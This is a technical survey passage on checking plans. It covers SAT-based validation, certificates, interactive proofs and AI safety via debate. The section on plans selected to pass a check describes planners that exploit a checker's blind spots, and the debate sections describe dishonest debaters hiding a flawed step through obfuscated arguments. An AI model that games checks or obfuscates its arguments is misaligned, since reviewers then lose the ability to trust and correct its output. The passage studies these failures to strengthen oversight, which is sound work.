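A validator can also check a plan exactly without going through the starting states one by one. In practice, validators turn the plan into a formula, the reverse of what the coNP proof does, and give it to a SAT solver, a program that looks for an assignment of values that makes a formula true.

Fang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Improvements to the Generate-and-Complete Approach to Conformant Planning*, use this method, which earlier planners introduced. The formula has a separate copy of each variable for the start and for the moment after each action. For every variable x and every step i, it includes the rule

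xᵢ ↔ (the action makes x true) or (xᵢ₋₁ and the action does not make x false).

The formula also requires the first copies to describe a possible starting state, and it requires some precondition or part of the goal to fail. Any solution therefore gives a starting state from which the plan fails. If the solver proves there is no solution, the plan is valid.

In one example, a robot starts in an unknown square of a five-by-five grid and has to reach the centre. A move into a wall has no effect. After a move to the left, the robot is in column 1 exactly when it was in column 1 or column 2 before. The plan "left, up" works from only one square, so the solver can return any of the other 24 as a counterexample. A valid plan is to go left four times and up four times, which always leads to the top-left corner, then right twice and down twice. With ten variables and twelve steps, the formula for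 this plan has 130 copies of variables.

Their planner uses these counterexamples to repair its plans. It starts with a plan that works from one starting state and uses the solver to find another from which the plan fails. It adds actions to deal with that state and repeats the process until the solver finds no more failures. The planner solved 989 of 1,179 test problems from fifty domains, with an hour allowed for each problem. The best of the eight other planners solved 784.

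One coin-collecting problem had 10¹⁶ possible starting states. The planner took 24 seconds, including repairs, to find a valid plan of 1,009 steps, using only 84 of those states. Simulating the plan from every starting state would have taken more than 10¹⁹ steps.

Checking times vary a good deal between domains. The figures below are the total time the planner spent on checks while solving a problem, averaged over the problems in each domain that every version of the planner could solve.

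| Domain | Average length of plan | Average checking time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs in packages | 81 | 0.04 |
| Centre of a cube | 219 | 2.9 |
| Objects into a bin | 1,291 | 17.6 |
| Coins | 926 | 33.9 |
| Blocks | 203 | 40.6 |
| *Retrieve* | 985 | 171 |
| *Reward* | 777 | 304 |

The plans for the blocks and the cube are about equally long, but checking took fourteen times as long for the blocks. This fits their widths, since the blocks have the maximum width and the cube has width 1, although the planner may also have made more checks on the blocks. However, width does not reliably predict how fast a SAT solver runs. The sorting problems also have the maximum width, but their checks took less than four seconds on average. Those problems are also small enough that an older planner, which simulates every starting state, solved all fifteen.

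Checking time also depends on how the formula is written. In the bin domain, Fang and colleagues cut it from 244 to 20 seconds by removing redundant variables from the formula, with no change in average plan length. When they also removed redundant actions from plans, checking became faster in most domains but took seven times as long in the blocks domain. They explain that a different formula can lead the solver to a different counterexample, which changes the rest of the planner's search.

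### How far the benchmark results carry over

These results show that some large plans can be checked even though the general problem is coNP-hard. They are weaker evidence about the plans that organisations carry out, because researchers wrote the benchmarks to test planners. Researchers can easily enlarge a benchmark by adding packages, rooms or coins, and the width stays at 1 if the added objects don't affect one another. In a company's computer systems, many services may depend on the same network, permissions and staff. These shared resources can link facts that would otherwise be separate, as happens with the robot that can carry only one object.

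Overall success rates also depend on how many problems each domain contributes. Five of the fifty domains supply 476 of the 1,179 problems that Fang and colleagues used. Their planner solved 95% of those 476 problems but 77% of the rest. Neither figure is an estimate of the share of real plans that a validator could check.

A planner may fail on a benchmark entirely because of how it searches, so the time it takes to find a plan doesn't show how hard the plan is to check. In one benchmark, a robot starts in an unknown corner of a 24-by-24 grid and has to reach the centre. A planner called POND found no plan in two hours, while Palacios and Geffner's exhaustive method found a 202-step plan in less than a second. The robot has only four possible starting states, so a validator can check that plan with four short simulations.

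Running times can also jump between problems that look alike. Fang and colleagues' planner took 10 seconds to solve one problem about a ring of rooms and 169 seconds for the next in the series, excluding time spent reading the input. These figures include the search for a plan as well as the checks. An organisation that has checked a hundred similar plans within a minute each can't be sure that the next check will finish in time.

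When an exact check runs out of time, the reviewer still doesn't know whether the plan is valid. The reviewer can reject all such plans, but will then lose some good ones, just as with an incomplete check. Approving them gives no guarantee that they are valid, and it gives the planner a reason to submit plans that are slow to check.

### Plans selected to pass a check

A check's average accuracy can be misleading if the planner keeps only the plans that pass. Suppose a check accepts every valid plan and wrongly accepts 1% of invalid ones. If nine in ten candidate plans are valid, only about one accepted plan in 900 is invalid. On a harder task, where only one candidate in a thousand is valid, 100,000 candidates would include about 100 valid plans and 999 invalid plans that pass. A planner that submits candidates until one is accepted would then end up with an invalid plan about 91% of the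 time, even though the check's error rates are the same in both cases.

The planner in this example chooses its candidates without knowing which faults the check misses. A planner that learns this could do worse damage by producing those faults, either deliberately or because doing so is rewarded.

Experiments with conformant planners show a version of this effect. CPCES, a planner by Grastien and Scala, keeps a list of starting states and looks for a plan that works from all of them. A SAT solver then looks for another starting state from which the plan fails, and CPCES adds it to the list and plans again. Fang and colleagues report that a version of CPCES needed about 42 rounds on average for one group of bin problems, so about forty plans in a row worked from every state on the list but failed from a new one.

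CPCES builds each plan to work from the listed starting states, and nothing in that process makes the plan work from the others. The plan can therefore fail from an unlisted state even though CPCES wasn't designed to deceive anyone. The same problem can arise when a reviewer always tests plans on the same hundred scenarios and the planner has access to them. An exact check avoids the problem because it covers all the starting states, including those the planner ignored.

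A stronger claim is that an optimising planner will drift towards plans that even an exact check can't settle in the time available. If a reviewer approves any plan in which no fault has been found by a deadline, the invalid plans that get through are those whose faults take longest to find. The coNP proof also shows how a planner could construct such plans, by taking a formula that is hard for solvers and turning it into a plan. The experiments described here don't test this claim, because a slow check gave their planners no benefit and added to the running time of most of them.

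Selection can also help the reviewer. Son and colleagues' planners searched only for plans that a quick, sound check could confirm, so every plan they returned was valid in the model. Pressure to pass a sound check pushes a planner towards plans that are easy to confirm, but the planner may miss a valid plan or return a longer one. An unsound check, such as a fixed set of test scenarios, does not guarantee that the plans it passes are valid.

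### Language models as plan checkers

When there is no formal domain model, developers often ask a language model to judge a plan. The model can reject valid plans and accept invalid ones, so it is not a sound check. When developers use it to select plans, the results depend on how often it accepts invalid ones.

*Plan-Bench* (2026) tests how well 28 models that process both images and text can reason and plan in physical settings. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, marks their answers. Its verdicts matched those of human markers on all 200 answers in a random sample. If the true rate of disagreement were 1.5% or more, the chance of finding no disagreement in a sample of this size would be less than 5%.

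But DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the correct answer to each question, along with hints about acceptable alternatives when there was more than one, such as steps that could come in a different order. It only had to compare an answer with a key, which is much easier than working out whether an unfamiliar plan would succeed. The comparison also doesn't measure how often people misjudge plans, because it used the human markers as the standard.

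*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) questions the use of language models as judges when no such key is available. It argues that a judge that hasn't been shown to be better at the task than the model it is judging may be unable to solve the problem, and so unable to recognise a correct solution. To measure the uncertainty in such verdicts, the paper's experiments had GPT-5-mini judge the same set of plans three times. The larger GPT-5.4 wrote the plans for problems from two language-model benchmarks, PlanBench (unrelated to *Plan-Bench*) and Google's Natural Plan.

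The argument doesn't hold in general, because a judge doesn't always have to be able to solve the problem. If the starting state is known and the plan is a list of actions, the judge only has to track the state through each action. A weaker model that did this carefully could judge plans it could never have found. The argument is stronger when many starting states are possible, since the judge then has to find a failing case or a reason why there is none.

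*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* reports that some calendar problems in Natural Plan have several valid solutions, but the answer key lists only one. A judge that correctly accepted an unlisted solution would appear wrong. Models also lost marks because they counted travel time differently from the key.

For plans with a formal domain model, researchers can avoid this problem by checking a judge's verdicts against those of a validator. VAL can determine whether a plan is valid when the world is fully known, and a SAT-based check can do so for many conformant plans. The test should report separately how often the judge accepts invalid plans and how often it rejects valid ones, because a judge that accepted everything would be right 90% of the time on a set in which 90% of the plans were valid. The test should also include invalid plans that a planner selected because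 an earlier version of the judge accepted them, since a judge that does well on randomly chosen faults may do much worse on these.

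## Proofs supplied by the planner

The checks described so far use only a plan and a domain model. A planner often also has information about why its plan works, which it could supply as a certificate. A certificate is extra evidence that lets a checker confirm the plan's validity with less work. The checker doesn't have to trust the planner, because a sound check rejects any certificate for a false claim.

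For a conformant plan, a certificate can be a series of conditions, one for the start and one for the moment after each action. In the example where any of a hundred packages may contain a bomb, the condition after the seventh dunking is "packages 1 to 7 are safe". The checker confirms three things:

- The first condition holds in every possible starting state.
- Each action is applicable whenever the condition before it holds, and always makes the next condition true.
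- The last condition implies the goal.

This takes about a hundred small checks instead of 2¹⁰⁰ simulations. The list of known literals described earlier generates such conditions automatically, but it can miss one the proof needs, as it does for the plan *flush, dunk*. If the planner supplies the missing condition, that the package is safe at the end, the checker only has to confirm that dunking leaves the package safe whether or not it was armed.

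Valid conformant plans can't all have certificates that are short and quick to check unless NP equals coNP. This limit applies to every certificate format, but only in the worst case, so many of the plans people want to use may still have short certificates.

### Proofs of unsatisfiability

When a SAT-based validator finds no failing run, its solver can write out a proof that the plan's formula has no solution. Resolution, one simple kind of proof, has a single rule, which derives "A or B" from "A or x" and "B or not x".

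The earlier coNP proof used the clauses (x₁ or x₂), (not x₁) and (not x₂). Resolving the first two gives x₂, and resolving that with the third gives a clause with no literals, which no assignment can satisfy. These two steps replace the table of four starting states. A checker can test each step on its own, without knowing how the solver found it. But the reviewer must produce the formula from the plan and the domain model, because otherwise a planner could supply a correct proof for a different formula.

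Such proofs are routine in SAT research. Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, note that SAT competitions require them in standard formats, and that researchers have formally verified some of the checkers. But resolution proofs for complex problems may run to petabytes, according to Couillard, Czerner and colleagues (2023), in *Making IP = PSPACE Practical*. At a gigabyte per second, a checker would need more than eleven days to read one petabyte.

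### Proofs that no plan exists

A planner may also report that a task is impossible. A validator such as VAL can't check this claim, because there is no plan to simulate. *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning* (Eriksson, Röger and Helmert, 2017) proposes that the planner supply an inductive certificate, which is a set of states that contains the starting state, contains no goal state, and has no action leading out of it.

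Suppose the old machine breaks down before the server move begins, so *old-on* is false and no action can make it true. The planner can submit the set of states in which *old-on* and *retired* are both false. *Start* changes neither variable, and *copy* and *retire* both require *old-on*, so no action leads out of the set. The set contains no goal state because the goal requires *retired*. Both conditions are needed, because some states in which *old-on* is false are goal states, and retiring a machine that is still running leads out of the set of states in which *retired* is false.

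This set contains eight of the model's 32 states. If the model had 25 more variables that the argument did not use, the same short description would cover more than 268 million states.

Every impossible task has an inductive certificate, because the set of all reachable states is one, but that set may have no short description. Eriksson and colleagues use restricted kinds of formulas and diagrams so that a checker can test a certificate in time polynomial in its size. No format can keep all the certificates short unless NP equals PSPACE, since deciding that no plan exists is PSPACE-complete. For epistemic planning in general, no format can give every impossible task a finite certificate. If one did, a program could decide whether a plan exists by searching for plans and certificates at the same time until it found one or the other, but that question is undecidable.

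*A Proof System for Unsolvable Planning Tasks* (Eriksson, Röger and Helmert, 2018) lets a planner build its proof in steps. Each step shows that some set of states is dead, meaning that no plan can pass through it. For example, a set is dead if it contains no goal state and every action from it leads back into the set or to states already shown to be dead. Once the starting state is shown to be dead, the task is unsolvable. A proof built this way can combine results from different search methods, and if it is wrong, the checker can identify the step that fails.

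They tested several planners on 697 impossible tasks, with thirty minutes for each planner and four hours for the checker. Two of the planners used A\*, a search algorithm guided by estimates of the remaining cost, and another learned from dead ends:

| Planner | Solved without writing a proof | Solved and wrote a proof | Proof confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A\* with the hᵐᵃˣ estimate | 211 | 168 | 167 |
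| A\* with the merge-and-shrink estimate | 230 | 191 | 184 |
| Clause learning | 385 | 386 | 383 |

The checker confirmed almost every proof it received. Writing the proofs was a bigger obstacle for the two A\* planners, which ran out of time or memory on about a fifth of the tasks they could solve without writing a proof. Proof size also depended heavily on the format. In one extreme case, a stepwise proof took 60 KiB and an inductive certificate for the same task took 19.2 GiB, more than 300,000 times as much. In the 2017 experiments, checking time grew only slightly faster than certificate size.

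The checker also exposed a discrepancy in the clause-learning planner, whose proofs were at first invalid in two domains. Eriksson and colleagues found that the program was using facts about which variables could not be true together, although the published description of the algorithm didn't include them. The proofs passed once they included these facts.

*Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) extends certification to actions that take time and may overlap. It translates the planning task into a network of timed automata, which are state machines with clocks, and uses an existing method to certify that the goal is unreachable. A proof in Isabelle/HOL covers both the translation and the certificate checker, so users don't have to trust the program that searches for the certificate.

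### Proofs that no plan is cheaper

An inductive argument can also prove that a plan is optimal. Dold and colleagues have the planner submit a statement about states and the cost of reaching them. The statement must hold for the initial state at cost zero, and every action must preserve it. It must also imply that reaching any goal state costs at least as much as the plan.

For the original server move, with a cost of one per action, the planner could submit three rules:

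- If *new-on* is true, the cost so far is at least 1.
- If *copied* is true, the cost so far is at least 2.
- If *retired* and *data-safe* are both true, the cost so far is at least 3.

All three rules hold at the start because *new-on*, *copied* and *retired* are false. *Start* adds 1 to the cost, so it preserves the first rule. *Copy* requires *new-on*, so the cost is at least 2 afterwards. *Retire* keeps the data safe only if *copied* is true, in which case the cost is at least 3 afterwards. Any plan that reaches the goal therefore has a cost of at least 3, so the checker can confirm that *start, copy, retire* is optimal without considering any other plan.

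For larger tasks, Dold and colleagues show how A\* can record such a proof while it searches. In theory, this multiplies the running time by only a constant factor, as long as recording also slows the method that supplies A\*'s estimates by only a constant factor. The proof contains an entry for every state that A\* expands, so expanding a billion states produces at least a billion entries.

Looping policies can have inductive certificates too. The planner supplies a set of configurations that contains every starting configuration and that the policy never leaves. In each configuration in the set, either the policy's next action must be applicable or the policy must stop with the goal reached. To show that the policy always stops, the planner also gives a rule that assigns a whole number to each configuration, such as the number of machines still to be moved, and the checker confirms that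 every step reduces this number. A billion-step run can have a certificate a few lines long if the planner can find a simple set and rule.

### The sum-check protocol

If every certificate is too long to read, the reviewer can question the planner instead. In an interactive proof, a prover makes a claim and a verifier tests it by asking questions that depend partly on random numbers. The prover may have unlimited computing power, but the verifier must finish in polynomial time. An honest prover always convinces the verifier of a true claim, while the verifier rejects a false claim with high probability, whatever the prover does. The soundness error is the maximum probability that the verifier accepts a false claim.

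The sum-check protocol proves claims about counts. Suppose a plan has two unknown bits, x and y, and works unless both are 0. The polynomial

g(x, y) = x + y − xy

is 1 when the plan works and 0 when it fails. The prover claims that the plan works from three of the four starting states, so the four values of g add up to 3. All the arithmetic is modulo 101, meaning that numbers count as equal if they differ by a multiple of 101.

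| Step | Verifier's calculation |
|---|---|
| The prover claims that the count is 3 | |
| The prover sends x + 1 | At x = 0 and x = 1, the values are 1 and 2, which add up to 3 |
| The verifier picks x = 5 at random | x + 1 is now 6 |
| The prover sends 5 − 4y | At y = 0 and y = 1, the values are 5 and 1, which add up to 6 |
| The verifier picks y = 7 at random | 5 − 4y is now −23 |
| The verifier calculates g(5, 7) itself | 5 + 7 − 35 = −23, so it accepts |

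The prover gets x + 1 by adding g(x, 0) and g(x, 1), and it gets 5 − 4y by setting x to 5 in g. Each round halves the number of terms in the claimed sum, until only one value of g is left to check.

Suppose the prover falsely claims that the count is 4, which would mean that the plan is valid. It can't send x + 1, because the values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. It has to send a different linear polynomial, such as the constant 2. Two different linear polynomials agree at no more than one point, here x = 1. If the verifier picks 1, the prover can answer truthfully from then on and the verifier will accept the false claim. Otherwise the prover has to defend another false sum in the second round, where it again has at most one chance in 101. The soundness error is therefore at most 2/101, or about 2%. Five independent repetitions reduce it to about three in a billion.

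With n unknown bits, a polynomial of degree at most d in each variable, and a prime modulus p, the soundness error is at most nd/p. The modulus must also be larger than the number of starting states, because otherwise the verifier couldn't distinguish some counts. In the earlier example, where the plan fails from only one of 2³⁰ starting states, a million random tests would almost certainly miss the failure. The sum-check protocol takes thirty rounds, and with the modulus 2⁶¹ − 1, a prover that claims the plan always works has less than one chance in 10¹⁶ of convincing the verifier. The protocol does better because the verifier can use values other than 0 and 1, and changing g for one starting state also changes the polynomial at most of the other points.

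The prover must not know the random numbers in advance. If it knew that the verifier would pick x = 5, it could claim a count of 4 and send 57x + 24. The values at 0 and 1 add up to 105, which equals 4 modulo 101. The value at 5 is 309, which equals 6 modulo 101, the correct value. The rest of the conversation would go as in the table. A record of an interactive proof therefore does not convince a third party who suspects that the verifier and the prover agreed on the numbers beforehand.

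### What interactive proofs cover

To use the protocol on a longer plan, the verifier converts the plan's formula into a polynomial. "Not x" becomes 1 − x, "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes x + y − xy. Repeated multiplication can raise the degree exponentially, so Couillard and colleagues replace powers such as x² with x, since the two are equal when x is 0 or 1. The protocol has extra rounds to check these replacements.

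Interactive proofs of this kind exist for exactly the questions in PSPACE, by the theorem IP = PSPACE. They therefore cover conformant plans, the probability thresholds of loop-free plans, looping policies, and the epistemic plans whose validation is PSPACE-complete. They also cover the claim that a factored model has no plan.

The theorem also implies that no interactive proof with one prover and a polynomial-time verifier can work for all knowledge-based programs with loops, however powerful the prover is. Validating these programs is EXPSPACE-complete, and PSPACE is provably smaller than EXPSPACE.

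For the plans that the theorem covers, the prover may have to do an enormous amount of work. With thirty unknown bits, the obvious way to compute the first message is to evaluate the plan from all 2³⁰ starting states. An honest prover may therefore have to solve the counting problem even if the reviewer only wants to know whether the plan always works. A planner that has used a SAT solver to rule out failures hasn't done this count and may be unable to do it.

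Instead of starting the count again, the prover can reuse a solver's binary decision diagrams, which represent a yes/no function as a graph and store identical parts only once. Couillard and colleagues show that these diagrams already contain nearly everything the prover needs to answer the verifier. On the benchmarks, running the prover took about 2.8 times as long as building the diagrams.

The method was tested on formulas that combine "for every" and "there is", not on plans. With a limit of ten minutes per formula, the program solved 96 of 172 formulas, while three other solvers solved between 87 and 98. In a separate test on a domino game, the program took 25 seconds on the largest problem without a solution. The prover and the verifier exchanged 133 MiB of data, and the verifier needed one second. An older program that writes conventional proofs took 80 minutes and produced a 7.3 GiB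 proof, which took 91 minutes to check. This gap is partly because the older program and its checker are written in Python, which is slow, and store their proofs as text.

The soundness error was at most about one in 800 million across the 172 formulas, and repeating the verification reduces it further. But the prover slows down as its diagrams grow, and Couillard and colleagues leave open whether modern SAT solvers could support a similar protocol.

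A planner could also use cryptography to avoid sending a long proof. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, point to widely used protocols that let a verifier quickly confirm any NP statement. A planner could use one to show that it has an unsatisfiability proof of a given length. The planner would still have to find the proof, and the guarantee holds only against cheating provers limited to polynomial time.

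### Debate between two AI systems

The sum-check verifier ends by calculating g(5, 7). No starting state has x = 5 and y = 7, but the verifier can still calculate the value because it has a formula for g. Suppose instead that g(x, y) is a person's judgment of whether the plan's result is acceptable in situation (x, y). The person can judge the four real situations, but the question about (5, 7) makes no sense. Chen and colleagues point out that, in general, classical interactive proofs require a mathematically defined computation. They don't carry over when the computation consults an oracle, meaning a source of answers, such as a person or a database, whose workings the verifier can't inspect.

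Debate removes this obstacle by adding a second prover. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge. It proves that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a polynomial-length debate leads to the right answer.

The halving method used earlier for plan existence shows how this can work. Suppose a defender claims that a looping policy with predictable actions reaches the goal after 2³⁰ steps, and a critic disagrees. The defender states the configuration halfway through the run. If the original claim is false, the claim about at least one half is also false, and the critic chooses which half to dispute. After thirty rounds, they disagree about a single step, and the judge simulates it. Every question concerns real configurations, so a person who can evaluate one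 step could also be the judge.

Both debaters need to know what happens during a run of more than a billion steps, and in general optimal play can require unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives protocols in which the honest debater needs little more computation than it would take to solve the problem alone, and the number of human judgments doesn't grow with the size of the problem. In the paper's example of an AI-written contract, a person would have to read only a small, fixed number of sentences. The paper also extends its results to human judgments that are partly random.

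Debate reduces the judge's work much more than the debaters'. To refute a conformant plan, the critic only has to name a starting state from which it fails, but finding one may be intractable. If the critic finds none, the judge can accept the plan as valid only if the critic would have found such a state had one existed.

### Arguments with a hidden flaw

A dishonest debater can exploit this by breaking a false claim into parts so that neither side can tell which part is wrong. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) uses the example of prime numbers. Suppose x is the product of two different, very large primes, and a debater claims that x is prime. It divides the whole numbers from 2 to √x into a thousand ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no divisor of x. Exactly one of these claims is false. The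 opponent can quickly determine that x isn't prime using a fast test, but finding the false claim would help it factor x, and no known method can efficiently factor numbers of this size. If the opponent picks a range at random, it has a 99.9% chance of disputing a true claim and losing.

In prover-estimator debate, the opponent gives a probability for each claim instead of choosing one to dispute. It can assign 99.9% to each of the thousand claims, which is consistent with one of them being false. The first debater must then identify a wrong estimate, but it can't because it doesn't know where the divisor is either, so the obfuscation no longer helps.

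The protocol ensures that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent, but only under a stability assumption, which is roughly that small errors in the estimates do not add up to a different final answer. This could be a serious restriction for plan validation. If a plan fails from one starting state in a billion, it works from every state in almost any small group, and an estimator would have to be extremely accurate to distinguish it from a valid plan.

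### From a formal judge to a human one

The theorems assume that the judge answers the last small question correctly, or at least often enough for repetition to help. Chen and colleagues also list the assumptions that the debaters have the right incentives and equal abilities, and that one of them is truthful. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

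Experiments with human judges usually test something different from the theorems, because the judges decide a whole question after reading or hearing arguments instead of checking one small step. Results have varied with the set-up. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes two earlier studies that used the same collection of reading questions but reached opposite conclusions about whether debate helps. The study that found a benefit attributed the difference to longer debates, judges who couldn't read the story at all, and the judges' freedom to ask questions.

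*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total, on questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), and judges who were highly confident after the debate were more reliable than the others. The paper also states that the benefit carried over to related subtopics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the reported p-value is 1.0, so the data provide no evidence for this.

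When weaker language models were the judges, the effect of debate on accuracy ranged from significant improvement to decline. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) states a more favourable conclusion in its title, but it also warns that debate judges may share known biases of AI judges, such as preferring longer answers or whichever answer comes first. Repeating a judgment doesn't correct a bias that affects every judgment the same way.

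Some of the measured effects may come from how researchers run the debates. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that structured debate could change an AI judge's accuracy by about as much as switching to a larger model. But the experiments did not adequately record unreadable answers, tie-breaking and abstentions, so it is unclear how much of the change was due to the arguments.

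Chen and colleagues show that a single prover, without a second debater, is enough when the computation is robust, meaning its result stays the same if a small fraction of the human answers change. The verifier can then check a random sample of the answers. Suppose an AI system proposes a plan of 10,000 steps, and a person could judge whether each step is acceptable. If the reviewer only wants to rule out a rate of unacceptable steps of 1% or more, they can check 300 steps at random, which gives at least a 95% chance of finding a bad step if the rate is that high.

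If a single unacceptable step is enough to reject the plan, the question is not robust. With one bad step among 10,000, the same 300 checks have only a 3% chance of finding it. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no single-prover protocol can efficiently handle every computation of this kind, because the verifier may have to check every answer. They suggest that taking the majority answer from several people could make a computation more robust. This protects against occasional mistakes about individual steps, but the final verdict is still just as sensitive to a step that really is bad.

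A capable and honest critic could point to the bad step, so the human reviewer would have to judge only that step. For any part of the dispute that the domain model covers, a program can simulate the step in the reviewer's place. If the critic uses a SAT solver and finds no fault, the reviewer can ask the critic for a proof of unsatisfiability. A checked proof establishes that the plan is valid in the model, even if the critic was working with the planner.

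## Valid in the model and valid in the world

When a validator accepts the plan *start, copy, retire*, it has proved that if the domain model is right, the plan retires the old machine and keeps the data safe. A company about to carry out the plan also needs to know that the model is accurate enough. It is accurate enough if every way the plan could really unfold matches some run in the model. Every run in the model reaches the goal, so every real one then does too. The model can still leave out details that don't affect whether the plan works, such as the colour of the machines.

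### What the model leaves out

Leaving a single fact out of the model can break the plan.

| What the model omits | What happens in reality |
|---|---|
| A precondition: *copy* needs a password that the technicians don't have | *Copy* fails, and if the technicians go on to *retire* anyway, they lose the data |
| An effect: *start* overloads the power supply and shuts down the old machine | *Copy* fails because the old machine is off |
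| A starting state: the old machine may have crashed overnight | *Copy* and *retire* both fail |

In all these cases the proof is still correct, because it is only about the model. A formally verified validator or a checked proof of unsatisfiability would give the same result, since both start from the same model.

The qualification problem is the difficulty of listing everything that must be true for an action to succeed. *Copy* also needs enough disk space, an intact cable and no software update that restarts the machine halfway through, and nobody can be sure the list is complete. The ramification problem is the difficulty of stating everything an action changes indirectly. If the building's door locks depend on the old machine, *retire* disables them too.

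People often discover a missing precondition when they try the action and it fails. A missing side effect may go unnoticed for much longer because the plan can still reach its stated goal, as the plan that disables the door locks does.

### Adding more starting states

A modeller can represent each doubt as an unknown fact about the initial state. For example, the value of a hidden variable *overload* could be unknown, and the action *start* could have the conditional effect of shutting down the old machine if *overload* is true. A conformant plan then has to work whether or not the power supply can handle the load.

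Including doubts about the starting state in the model makes the plan harder to check. Twenty independent doubts give more than a million possible starting states, and the doubts enter through conditional effects, which make validation coNP-complete. Including them may also leave no valid plan. If the old machine may have crashed and no action can restart it, no plan is guaranteed to retire it, even one that branches on observations. The modeller could accept a weaker goal, such as calling a specialist if the machine is down. But none of this helps with doubts the modeller never thought of.

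### Models with marked gaps

A reviewer can ask in what share of the plausible models a plan works, rather than requiring it to work in all of them. In *Robust planning with incomplete domain models*, Nguyen, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017) study models in which the modeller marks some preconditions and effects of actions as possible. Each way of deciding which of these are real gives a completion, which is an ordinary domain model, so K possible preconditions and effects give 2ᴷ completions. The robustness of a plan is the total probability of the completions in which it reaches the goal. If all completions are equally likely, this is the share of completions in which the plan works.

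*Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* (Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do, 2011) gives the example of a robot whose gripper may have a fault that stops it from lifting heavy balls. If the fault exists, every attempt fails, so trying again doesn't help. Repeating the infection test likewise didn't help when a substance in the patient's blood interfered with it.

They also work through an abstract example with three annotations, which we can turn into a story about the server move. The goal is to get a complete set of records onto the new machine. The plan is to copy them from the old machine and then restore last night's backup as well. The modeller is unsure about three things:

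- *Copy* may require a licence, which the company doesn't have.
- *Restore* may produce a complete set of records.
- *Restore* may cancel any licence the company has.

No later step needs a licence, so the last annotation makes no difference to this plan. The eight completions therefore form four pairs.

| *Copy* needs a licence | *Restore* is complete | Plan | Probability if all completions are equally likely | Probability if a licence is 90% likely to be needed |
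|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | works | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| yes | no | fails | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| no | yes | works | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| no | no | works | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The plan works in six of the eight completions, so its robustness is 0.75. If the modeller thinks there is a 90% chance that copying needs a licence, the robustness falls to 0.55.

These figures depend on the assumption that an action whose preconditions are false changes nothing and that the agent carries on with the plan. Nguyen and colleagues chose this rule so that a later action can make up for one that fails. Under the stricter definition of validity used so far, the plan fails whenever copying needs a licence, and its robustness is 0.5, or 0.1 with the modeller's estimate. Carrying on makes sense when the next step is a fallback, but in the original server move the agent would retire the old machine even after the copy had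 failed.

With thirty annotations there are more than a billion completions. Nguyen and colleagues prove that computing robustness is #P-complete, even if all completions are equally likely. They reduce from counting the satisfying assignments of a formula in which each clause joins two variables with "or" and no variable is negated.

One way to do this is to give each variable xᵢ an action with a single possible effect, which makes pᵢ true. For a clause such as (x₁ or x₂), the plan then has two more actions, one with precondition p₁ and one with precondition p₂, and each makes a variable c true. The agent skips any action whose precondition is false, so c becomes true exactly when p₁ or p₂ is true. The goal is to make every clause's c true. The plan's robustness is the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2ⁿ, where n is the number of x variables. Setting every variable to true satisfies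 any formula of this kind, so finding one completion in which the plan works is easy, even though counting all such completions is hard.

A reviewer can estimate robustness by sampling, as with a plan's probability of success, but draws a completion at random for each simulation.

The inputs are a more serious weakness than the counting. The probabilities are the modeller's own estimates, and the method treats the annotations as independent. It also assumes that an action neither depends on nor changes any fact the modeller did not list for it. A plan with a robustness of 1 can therefore still fail if an action requires a password that the modeller did not list.

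### Testing a domain model

People can test a model by simulating plans whose outcomes they already know, with one simulation per plan. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher, 2026) describes positive test plans, which should work, and negative ones, which should fail. For the server move, *start, copy, retire* is a positive test and *copy, retire* is a negative one. If the modeller forgot that copying requires the new machine to be running, the negative plan will run without an error, which exposes the mistake.

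Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher also had language models repair faulty domain models. The repairs from the most accurate set-up passed 82% of the tests on average, but only 6% in one domain. Failed repairs are easy to catch by running the tests again with a validator, but this doesn't reveal gaps in the domain model that none of the test plans exercise.

A modeller who rewrites a trusted model can check that the new version is equivalent to the old one. Shrinah, Long and Eder (2021) present a tool in *D-VAL* that decides whether two domain models can solve the same problems, regardless of which objects the problems contain. The tool took less than 43 seconds on every model they examined. But if the trusted model omits something, such as the password, an equivalent model omits it too.

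### The Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

In May 1999, NASA software called the Remote Agent planned and carried out operations on the spacecraft Deep Space 1 for several days. *Remote Agent Experiment*, by Bernard, Gamble and colleagues, reports that developers and testers filed 233 problem reports on its planner, and that about 45% of these were related to the planner's model.

Some of these problems were discovered only in the last four months, after formal testing had ended. The tests were designed for turns of at most 20 minutes, but real turns could take more than an hour. The test generator covered every pair of parameter values, but one problem depended on three quantities at once: the engine's start-up time, the time until the next navigation window and the duration of a turn. In most of the late cases, the planner worked as designed but ran out of time before it found a plan.

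The engineers then used their knowledge of the model to work out when the structure of the plan would change. They found 25 such moments and ran 88 tests at or around them, instead of testing at each of the 172,800 times when the planner might have to replan. These tests uncovered two more bugs.

The failure in flight had a different cause. Less than a day into the experiment, the Remote Agent failed to switch off the ion engine when it should have, because two threads of the program that carried out the plan were waiting for each other. The planner had produced its plan correctly. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999), in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, note that this had never happened on the ground, despite thousands of opportunities. In a second run, a message about the engine never arrived, so the Remote Agent's record of the engine's state was wrong, but this had no serious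 consequences.

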